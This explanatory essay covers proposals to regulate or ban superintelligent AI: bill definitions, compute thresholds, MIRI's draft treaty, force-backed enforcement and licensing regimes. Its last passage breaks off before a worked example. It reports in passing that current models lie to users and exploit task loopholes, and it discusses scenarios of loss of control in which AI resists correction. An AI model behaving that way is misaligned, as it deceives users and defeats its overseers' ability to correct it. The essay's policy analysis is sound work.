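# Whether regulation can constrain the development of superintelligent AI, and what a global agreement would require

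## What superintelligence is and what it would mean to regulate its development

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has demonstrated such a system, but several AI companies aim to build one, and since 2025 campaigners and some legislators have called for laws to stop them or set conditions. People who agree that the technology could be catastrophic still disagree on whether governments, alone or together, could define a limit on its development, detect violations, and act in time.

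Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given moment, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Frontier developers are the companies or state bodies that build them. These systems perform better than specialists at some tasks and worse at others, and they are improving quickly.

A law would need to define where superintelligence begins, and proposed definitions differ. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term for AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Kolt requires only AI agents that generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable work. Lord Tarassenko, in a House of Lords debate,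 instead recommended Google DeepMind's five-level scale, which starts at the ability of an unskilled person (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026).

Small differences in how superintelligence is defined could change which AI systems a ban covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill Sanders and Casar brought to the US Congress in September 2026, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could argue that some current frontier models already qualify, so the ban might apply to products already on sale. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports a definition that is harder to meet, AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, which might not cover anything yet built.

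Both accounts of the American bill add a test of power, under which a system also counts if it could disempower humanity. A British draft, the campaign group ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, relies on power alone. It defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This definition avoids arguments about what counts as cognitive, but no regulator could safely test whether a system meets it. The broader kind of definition is also hard to apply. As TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out, officials would have to decide when improvement across many abilities becomes unacceptable. Both bills therefore attach most of their working duties to things an official can measure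 earlier.

Neither bill is law. The American one is in committee, and Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January. The British government will not back a ban but is exploring narrower measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

American official usage has meanwhile made the word "superintelligence" ambiguous. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the two terms mean the same thing in law, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), and a proposed new federal definition is due by late November. Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* that the president was rebranding AI with an existing term of art. The bills use the term in its older, narrower sense.

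### What goes into a frontier system

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The developer feeds in text and other data, cut into small pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token, or attempts a task and receives a score, and software then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. After trillions of tokens, the model has abilities that no engineer programmed. Training takes specialised chips, electricity, algorithms, data, and staff who know how to put these together.

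Compute is the amount of calculation the chips do, and people measure it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. There are two common ways to count. Starting from the model, training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token: two to produce the prediction and about four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs about

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

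To count operations from the hardware, one multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the running time. Ten thousand chips that peak at $10^{15}$ operations a second and run at 40% of peak would finish training the same model in about 17 days. The count from the model depends on the developer's records, but an inspector who can see only the building and its power supply can still attempt the count from the hardware.

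Under a compute threshold, legal restrictions apply once this count passes a set number. Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP and forbid runs above $10^{24}$. The House version of the American bill, as The Standard describes it, would start with a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations and let the head of a new department adjust it each year. The ten thousand chips in the example would pass these three thresholds after about 42 minutes, three days and 29 days. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that two existing models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 and 5 × $10^{24}$ FLOP, so a new run of that size would be illegal under their treaty but below the American threshold. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their threshold low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous.

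Chips are the input a state can most easily see and withhold, because they are expensive and specialised, come through a concentrated supply chain, and are needed by the thousands for frontier development. Electricity use also helps a state find large data centres, since grid operators will notice how much power they draw. ControlAI proposes that designated British suppliers of compute keep a register of their customers, how much compute each takes and, as far as the supplier knows, the purpose. A draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) would instead impose a moratorium on new AI data centres.

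The other inputs (algorithms, data and staff) are harder to regulate. An algorithm is an idea, and a better one lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute, so any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over time. Much training data is public, and all of it is easy to copy. ControlAI's draft would require developers to filter out material that teaches dangerous skills, but officials would need access to a company's files to check. A government can find out where the leading researchers work and ban them from certain projects, but it cannot remove their knowledge. Scher and colleagues would ban research that leads towards superintelligence and rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations.

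### Rules on development and rules on use

A rule on use governs what people do with a finished system. It might forbid a hospital from letting AI prescribe drugs unsupervised. A rule on development governs the building of the system, whether or not anyone ever sells it. A developer can run a new model internally for months before release, so a rule that applies only from the point of sale comes too late for dangers that arise before then.

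ControlAI's draft has separate offences for developing a superintelligence and for deploying or operating one. Scher and colleagues propose halting large training runs while leaving people free to use today's AI, so their monitors would have to distinguish chips training a model from chips running one.

The boundary between using AI and developing it is unclear when developers use AI to do AI research, because they are using the present model to help build the next. ControlAI would make such automated research a crime when the AI shapes the goals or methods of the work without a person approving each material stage in advance.

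### What oversight consists of

A safety constraint is a limit that developers must respect. It becomes regulatory oversight only when somebody sets the rule, finds out what developers are doing, judges whether they have breached the rule, and punishes or stops the breach. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work. For example, a country may have an excellent statute but no inspectors, or good inspectors who cannot interpret what they find.

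ControlAI's draft provides for all four. Parliament and the responsible minister would set the rules. Compute suppliers would have to file regular returns and report suspicions. Courts would judge cases, presuming that someone ran a substantial risk if their work materially improved a listed dangerous skill. An individual who built a superintelligence could face life imprisonment, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also order the forfeiture of the weights and, in most cases, their destruction.

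Unlike binding regulation, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026, leaves the companies to set the rules and punish breaches. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its layers as technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. These are mostly ways to find out what the companies are doing. The companies will work out standards among themselves, and no government appoints the auditor. Because the accord is voluntary, no court can fine a company for ignoring it, though it may well improve practice.

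The constraints themselves come in several kinds, which legislators can combine:

- A prohibition bars an activity whatever precautions the developer takes. Under ControlAI's draft it is no defence to have meant well or to have followed a voluntary code.
- A compute threshold applies a duty or a ban above a given amount of training compute. Officials can check it before anyone knows what the model can do.
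- A capability threshold applies when tests show a given level of ability. ControlAI lists four abilities to watch: cyberattack, manipulation of people, acquisition of money, and development of weapons and other high-risk technology. Each counts only if the AI can exercise it with no meaningful human direction.
- A required evaluation is a test that the developer must run or submit to. In the American bill, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, advanced models would need government approval before deployment, and the department could order a dangerous system disconnected, modified or disabled. A safety case asks for more than test results: the developer must argue, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated step. ControlAI's draft puts a similar burden on the minister, who would have to show Parliament which threats the required precautions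 address and why they suffice, and review that argument at least every six months.
- A duty to report obliges developers or their suppliers to tell the authorities about large training runs, customers or incidents. It stops nothing by itself.

### Why many want the limit first

Law on dangerous products has often followed accidents. Supporters of a ban think waiting for an accident would be fatal with superintelligence, because the accident might be a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Scher and colleagues argue that training produces behaviour nobody wrote, so engineers cannot reliably read a model's goals or adjust them by hand. Present models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues think a far more capable system with such faults could resist correction, and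 that the hardest faults would probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. By contrast, they think humanity would probably survive AI-assisted war, cyberattack or surveillance.

Alex Sobel, the MP behind the British bill, argued in PoliticsHome that nobody would control a superintelligence built by anything like today's methods, and that it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, warns against counting on luck with a technology beyond human control. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a law paper, reports that by late 2025 some 68,000 people had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. The paper describes pre-emptive regulation as having "moral clarity but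 practical difficulty".

ControlAI's bill defines superintelligence by its power to make the police and the army ineffective, then lets courts order its destruction. The Sanders and Casar bill would have a federal agency supervise the destruction. If a system met ControlAI's definition, it might be impossible to carry out the order. The penalties make sense against people caught before they have built such a system, which is why both bills also restrict earlier steps in development.

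Others doubt the premise. Some expect AI's abilities to grow gradually, so that failures of control would appear first in weaker systems, where developers could study and fix them. OpenAI's approach, as TechRadar reports it, is to raise the limits on AI's intelligence step by step as safety techniques improve, which fits that expectation. Another objection is that even a very clever program needs chips, power, money and human cooperation, all of which people can withdraw. Kolt imagines superintelligent agents operating within the legal order, making contracts, using courts and perhaps making laws jointly with humans. This assumes that much of the legal order survives their arrival.

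Scher and colleagues reply to the gradualists that once AI can carry out AI research, the step to substantially superhuman systems might take months or a few years, which would leave little time to fix problems. The evidence does not settle this disagreement. Misbehaviour in present models shows that training is unreliable, but not that a stronger model's misbehaviour would be impossible to correct. Worry about AI is widespread. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, though surveys measure worry rather than risk.

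### How reliable a limit would have to be

Suppose there are five frontier developers, and each has a 2% chance in any year of a breach that nobody corrects in time. (That could mean a 10% chance of a breach and an overseer who stops four in five.) Ten years of this makes 50 developer-years, and the chance of at least one uncorrected breach is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64,$$

or about 64%. To get it below 10%, each developer's yearly chance would have to fall to about 0.2%. The 2% is invented for illustration and estimates nothing, but the sum gives "reliably" a meaning: the chance of an uncorrected breach, added up over all developers and years, stays below a level that people have decided to accept.

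The calculation assumes that a breach at one developer or in one year does not change the odds of another, but real developers share methods, suppliers and regulators. If each year either all five developers had a breach or none did, the ten-year chance would drop to 18%, the same as for a single developer. Competition could increase the ten-year chance by raising every developer's annual risk above 2%.

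In most fields, 98% compliance would be excellent. Speeding and tax evasion do harm roughly in proportion to how often they happen, and fines, insurance and repairs deal with much of that harm afterwards. But if a single breach could end people's ability to correct anything, the chance of the first such breach matters more than average compliance. Not every illegal training run would produce a superintelligence. And if the doubters are right that people could usually recover, the 64% is the chance of a serious incident of the kind ordinary regulation exists to handle.

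Disagreement on these points has produced four main views. Supporters of an international ban want states to forbid the development of superintelligence everywhere, and to enforce the ban, until there is good reason to think it safe. Supporters of licensing would let frontier developers continue under domestic permits and audits, with an international inspectorate checking that each country enforces the rules. A third group would regulate what people do with AI and work to help societies withstand and recover from its failures. A fourth expects the limits to depend on what the strongest governments want and can impose on companies and on one another, regardless of the law.

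## The case for an enforced international ban

Supporters of a ban start from the claim that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under human control. Researchers call the missing skill alignment, meaning the ability to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that engineers can test what a model is good at without knowing how it works. He cited Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as saying that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside a model. Scher and colleagues add that developers have failed at much easier problems, such as stopping outsiders from wording a request so that a model does what its developer tried to forbid. The gradualists can accept all of this and still expect developers to find a method for alignment along the way.

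The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues also expect extinction by default, but they argue that even a 10% chance of it would justify a ban, because governments tolerate far less risk elsewhere. Nuclear regulators impose strict rules against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

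A system that escaped control in one country would endanger every other, so if only the cautious halted, the danger would remain and somebody else would take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause might gain a couple of years before a company somewhere else caught up. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher used the same reasoning to argue against plans for American companies to race ahead of China. He said such plans leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem, because that is how long the lead would be.

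Scher and colleagues argue for stopping now, before such a system exists, because nobody can reliably predict at what point in training a dangerous ability will appear, so a limit meant to stop training just before that point might come too late. Once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments have to police every use of it as well as any further training. More chips also spread around the world each year. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

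### Who wants a ban, and what kind

The shortest demand is the Statement on Superintelligence, a public call from late 2025 reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only with scientific agreement about safety and control and strong public support. The statement does not specify a limit on training, who would enforce the ban or who would judge the consensus, which probably made it easier for people with little else in common to sign. Miotti's list of supporters includes Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, quotes the organisers' polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement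 and 5% supported the status quo. A campaign's own poll is weak evidence of whether voters would accept a ban that required them to give something up.

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* begins with national laws. Each country would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, along with precursors such as automated AI research and hacking. Before running a system, companies would have to show that it will not use forbidden abilities, and developers of advanced AI would need a licence. Countries that had adopted these rules would then press for a treaty.

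ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. National measures would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from undoing those measures, and scientists would use the time to learn how to measure intelligence and build AI that people can control. A blog post by starship006 (2024) lists the plan's safety conditions: no AIs that improve other AIs, no AIs that can break out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a cap on general intelligence. The post objects that these conditions would be costly and that the measures needed to meet them would be unpopular. The condition on AIs improving AIs could also cover much ordinary software work.

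Campaigners' counts of supporters can mislead, because people have signed different things. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counts 125 British signatories to a statement that describes superintelligence as a security risk and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Someone could sign that statement and still prefer licensing to a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada goes further and calls on the government to negotiate an international regime prohibiting superintelligence.

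The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would start with the United States and China rather than with one country's law. It is also the most willing to use force. Miotti lists export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as measures against states that stay outside an agreement, while MIRI's draft also includes air strikes.

### What the draft agreement would do

Scher and colleagues published their draft, which has fifteen articles and a commentary on each, in November 2025. They describe its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

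Article I commits each party not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Parties must also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against development elsewhere. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so the article requires parties to presume that any unauthorised development beyond the agreed limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. An accuser would therefore need to prove only that someone had crossed a limit.

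The training limits, in Articles II and IV, depend on compute. The table shows how long 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would take to reach each limit.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7.3 days |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Report in advance; inspectors approve and monitor | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above $10^{23}$ FLOP, on a model that already exists | Forbidden | 73 days |
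| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Forbidden | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues assume low-precision arithmetic and chips working at half their peak speed. The 73 days follow from the same assumptions.

Before a training run in the monitored range, the developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute it will use. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list, and officials can halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities. They can also make exceptions, even above the upper limit, for work they consider safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

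Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit for existing models because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those models' weights are public and nobody can recall them, so the limit is meant only to prevent large upgrades.

Article V applies to any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares this to the cluster at a well-funded university lab. Each country would have 120 days to find all such clusters and move them to declared, monitored facilities. Owners could keep their chips and keep running existing models. Articles VI and VII extend the monitoring to chip factories and to what the chips are doing. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

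The 16-chip threshold is a compromise. Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be difficult to find, but they say the threshold might have to drop to eight. Sixteen chips would take two years to pass the main limit, and few people would run an illegal job for that long. But the threshold is poorly suited to the limit on existing models, which someone with 16 undeclared chips and a downloaded model could pass in about ten weeks.

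Article VIII restricts research, which Scher and colleagues call normally a bad idea. They rely on an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. To keep the same assurance, the largest permitted unmonitored cluster would have to shrink at that rate, and it would be down to a single chip when

$$\frac{16}{3^{t}} = 1, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 16}{\ln 3} \approx 2.5 \text{ years}.$$

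MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so home computers would come within range one to two years later. Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was by itself worth about two years of average progress.

The agreement would therefore restrict four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Officials would class each project as controlled, which means they would review it, or prohibited. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Specialised research, such as work on drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. Article IX has each country set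 up an agency to keep in touch with researchers and penalise violations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development.

### Who would run it, and how they would enforce it

Under Article III, an Executive Council makes the decisions and a Coalition Technical Body carries them out. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when they agree. It can add members. The head of the technical body may change compute limits at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

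*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead proposes a council with 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most decisions need only a majority. This spreads power more widely, but the United States and China could be outvoted on their own security. Scher and colleagues chose the two-member council because they think no agreement can work without both countries.

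Under Article VI, members would refuse by default to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. Scher and colleagues intend this to encourage countries to join, since members may buy and run chips under supervision.

Article XI governs disputes. A country under suspicion has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can tighten monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what Article XII calls protective actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states must first try measures such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the Security Council.

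Any member with credible evidence may take protective action against another member or a non-member. It must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate.

Article XIII lets the technical body test new models to see whether the limits need changing. Under Article XIV, only the council can amend the agreement. Article XV lets a country withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it remains a possible target after it leaves.

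The ban has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it in the text that accompanies the draft, but not in any of its fifteen articles: several years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single development project under global monitoring. Leaders might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power.

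### From today's politics to a treaty

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. MIRI replies that political will for a policy is often missing until it suddenly appears, and that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could create it. Scher and colleagues describe one possible path in stages, as a scenario rather than a recommendation.

The two governments would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They would also begin tracking their own chips. They would then set up secure lines between officials, make yearly confidential reports on the most consequential systems, and give advance notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking compliance only after these steps. The full agreement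 would follow, then years of work on alignment and its social effects, and finally the careful development of superintelligence.

This path is more plausible than a leap to a full treaty, but it conflicts with the argument for acting now, because training continues through the early stages while chips spread and algorithms improve. The annotated treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advises against smaller steps on the related grounds that the situation probably won't become much clearer before it is too late.

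Scher and colleagues also concede that technical progress could defeat the scheme. They believe it would be sufficient "if implemented today", and they kept that phrase when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. But their limits assume the algorithms of mid-2025. If algorithmic efficiency has continued to triple each year, a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in October 2026 achieves what would have taken nearly four times as much compute in mid-2025, about the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1. Negotiators would have to lower the limit to keep it equally strict.

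Another weakness is that the draft mainly polices training. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. Once models can do substantial AI research, monitors must check what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues say is much harder and might become impossible. A new kind of AI that needed few chips would also be a problem, because the draft depends on chips being scarce and visible.

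### What would the world give up?

A halt lasting decades would sacrifice whatever better general-purpose AI might have done for medicine, science and incomes. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, along with losses to industry and financial markets and the end of the American lead. They reply that people could keep today's models and developers could still build specialised ones. That would preserve real benefits for users, but not those of the better general systems the ban forbids, which Scher and colleagues do not estimate. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may not need an estimate, but for someone who puts it at one in a thousand, the size of those benefits could decide whether the ban is worthwhile.

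A shorter halt would have fewer drawbacks, and it might be enough if AI itself could do the alignment research quickly. OpenAI once had a team working towards this, and Scher and colleagues describe it as a key focus of one of Anthropic's teams. They doubt it would work, because early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, more capable ones would be more dangerous, and people would have to trust the systems or find a way to get useful work out of untrustworthy ones. They only outline these arguments. They also grant that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, and they defend a longer halt mainly as insurance, since leaders could always end it early.

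### Who would hold the power?

An agency that tracks chips and researchers could be very useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal authority, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards.

Supporters of a ban weigh the surveillance it would require against the tyranny a small group could impose with superintelligence. But the group would gain that power only if its superintelligence obeyed, and the case for a ban starts from the claim that nobody knows how to make one obey. If that claim is right, tyranny is an unlikely outcome of the present course, whereas surveillance would be a certain result of the ban. Tyranny and loss of control can both still count as dangers, since nobody knows whether a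 superintelligence would obey, but a higher chance of one means a lower chance of the other.

The safeguards also do little for other countries. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a mid-sized model would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, and Brazil would have no vote on changes to the rules. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting the current balance of power, and they allow for more council members. That explains why the United States and China might accept the terms, but it gives other governments little reason to consider them fair.

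The consensus rule also covers challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Article X makes no exception when the suspect is a council member, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own facilities. The other would then have to rely on its spies and the results of routine monitoring.

### Could enforcement start a war?

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that limited military action, or even war if the other side escalated, could be justified to save the human race. It argues that the need should rarely arise, because leaders who understood the danger would not want to build superintelligent AI. It also says governments should make clear beforehand that they would use force, so that nobody miscalculates. Scher and colleagues write the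 threat of force into their draft agreement because they think clarity makes it a better deterrent, and because doing so lets them add rules against its misuse.

Whether force would stay rare depends on how dangerous leaders think superintelligence is. The supplement concedes that a government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Yet Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% risk should be enough to bring governments into the agreement. A risk of about that size could persuade most states to sign but leave a few willing to cheat, in which case somebody would have to use force.

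Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the sanctions and sabotage against Iran's nuclear programme, the Israeli and American air strikes there in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The United States and China, the countries with the best chance of building a superintelligence, both have them, and a strike on either could start the kind of war that arms control exists to prevent. The promise not to retaliate binds only members. A member would also be most likely to break it when it believed that the evidence against it was mistaken, and the draft lets the attacker judge the evidence first. Scher and colleagues propose safeguards that limit the aims of an attack, but do not explain how two nuclear powers would stop fighting once they had started.

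### Who decides that it is safe?

The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence would keep the ban until scientists and the public agreed to lift it, but they don't specify how to measure either group's agreement. Another proposal, Keep the Future Human, would let an international agency raise the compute limit once developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety. Scher and colleagues' draft leaves the decision to the council. Either country could keep the ban in place indefinitely, perhaps because it was behind in the technology, and the two together could lift it even if most scientists advised against it.

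Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate, which is reasonable because alignment science barely exists. But their main condition for lifting the ban, years of success in solving alignment problems, is hard to reconcile with their own account of the danger. They expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems too capable for people to recover from a failure. During a ban, researchers could demonstrate success only on weaker systems, and somebody would eventually have to judge whether the same methods would work on a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reject licensing partly because no regulator or standards body knows how to align advanced AI. Whoever lifted the ban would need that knowledge too, though they would have had much longer to acquire it.

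## The case for licensing, audits and an international inspectorate

Supporters of licensing would let companies keep building frontier AI under conditions that a public authority sets and checks. The authority could also stop a project. Officials would start judging safety now, which a ban postpones, and would do so again for each new model.

Licensing and inspection would restrict companies and governments less than a ban, which is the main reason supporters think states could agree to them sooner. Companies would keep their products and income, and governments would keep the growth and medical research they hope for. Licensing has arguably begun in the United States. In June 2026 the government restricted one company's release and then relented, and Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* describes its handling of new models that month as de facto licensing. Mint also argues that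 permanently blocking such models is unworkable, because Chinese developers are only months behind and let anyone download most of theirs. Four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. But a licensing law may still be some way off, even if it is easier to pass than a ban. President Trump opposes binding rules, and Wiblin thinks Congress would struggle to find the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a veto.

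Supporters also think licensing is safer than voluntary promises. A company that slows down to test a model can lose customers to one that doesn't, so it has a reason to break its promise. If the law makes its rivals run the same tests, it risks losing fewer customers by being careful. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, proposes mandatory standards with outside checks and warns that without those checks, safety would still rest on "developer-made promises".

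### A treaty with a power to pause

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would apply this idea across borders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes rigorous oversight of any developer who trains a model above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model, the company's information security, and its governance, meaning who makes decisions and who can overrule them. All three audits are needed because thieves could steal a model that passed its tests, and managers could ignore a worrying result.

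A network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits. Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries have set up such institutes. The treaty would let training continue until the network found the risks unacceptable, and the network could then pause development. *New AI safety treaty paper out* (Barten, 2025) includes loss of control among those risks.

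Proposals for international agreements differ widely on how much computation should trigger oversight. Scholefield and colleagues list suggested thresholds from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would reach the lowest threshold in about four minutes. Existing law has tended to set higher thresholds, with $10^{25}$ in the European Union's AI Act and $10^{26}$ in a Biden-era US executive order. Most of these schemes let officials revise the number as algorithms improve.

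Some proposals add further tiers. One by Tolga Bilge would reserve training above $10^{23}$ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and forbid it altogether above $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Miotti once proposed a multinational consortium to do all training above $10^{24}$ FLOP. The same treaty can therefore license training at some levels of compute and ban it at higher ones.

The two approaches differ most when officials cannot agree. Under MIRI's draft ban, development stays halted until the United States and China both agree to resume it. Under the conditional treaty, development continues until the safety institutes act, so delay benefits developers. Scholefield and colleagues want an international agreement partly because competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. The same competition would put pressure on the institutes, since each works for a government that may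 want its own companies to win.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

An international body with authority over individual companies would need to see their models, and states with leading AI companies would worry that its inspectors might pass secrets to their home countries. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) try to avoid this by having the body certify countries instead of companies. National regulators would license and inspect companies, and an International AI Organization would check only whether each country's regulation met an agreed minimum standard. Trager and colleagues took the idea from the international organisations for civil aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

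Members would ban imports of any goods whose supply chains include AI from a country without a certificate, and they could also refuse to sell it specialised chips. Each country would normally prefer that others bear the cost of such sanctions, so Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that failed to impose the sanctions would risk losing its own certificate. Governments could then avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

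Poorer countries could join cheaply if the organisation offered to inspect companies on their behalf. Members would also share safe AI technology. Trager and colleagues hoped a summit could lead to agreement on the structure within six months, perhaps among a small group of states at first.

The trade penalty would work best on countries that need the members' markets more than the members need theirs. Revoking the certificate of the United States or China would disrupt the economies of the countries that revoked it, and both governments know that. The import ban would also be hard to administer now that so many businesses use AI. If an engineer in an uncertified country used a local model to help design a brake, customs officers elsewhere could not tell from the finished car.

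Military AI is outside the scheme. Trager and colleagues expected serious risks to appear first in private companies, and thought civilian rules would be useful practice for slower arms control talks. But a government wanting to avoid the standard could move a training run under its defence ministry. Trager later became less definite about the best approach. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) concluded that it was too soon to tell whether non-proliferation, a verification-based regime or an international monopoly would be most feasible.

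Other proposals give chips a larger role. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national regimes, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. "Chips for Peace", a framework published by Lawfare, starts with the United States and its democratic allies, which would regulate their own developers and share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out.

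### One training run, from registration to appeal

All these designs need something that an outsider can check. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the process of development and deployment in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. Focusing on process helps because an auditor can often establish what a company did even when nobody fully understands the model it produced. But a company can follow every rule and still build something dangerous, so at some point a person has to judge the model too.

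An imagined case shows where these checks would come. Suppose a company plans a training run of $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP on 100,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example, each managing $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. The run would take

$$\frac{3 \times 10^{26}}{10^{5} \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 7.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 87 days. The steps below combine features of several proposals.

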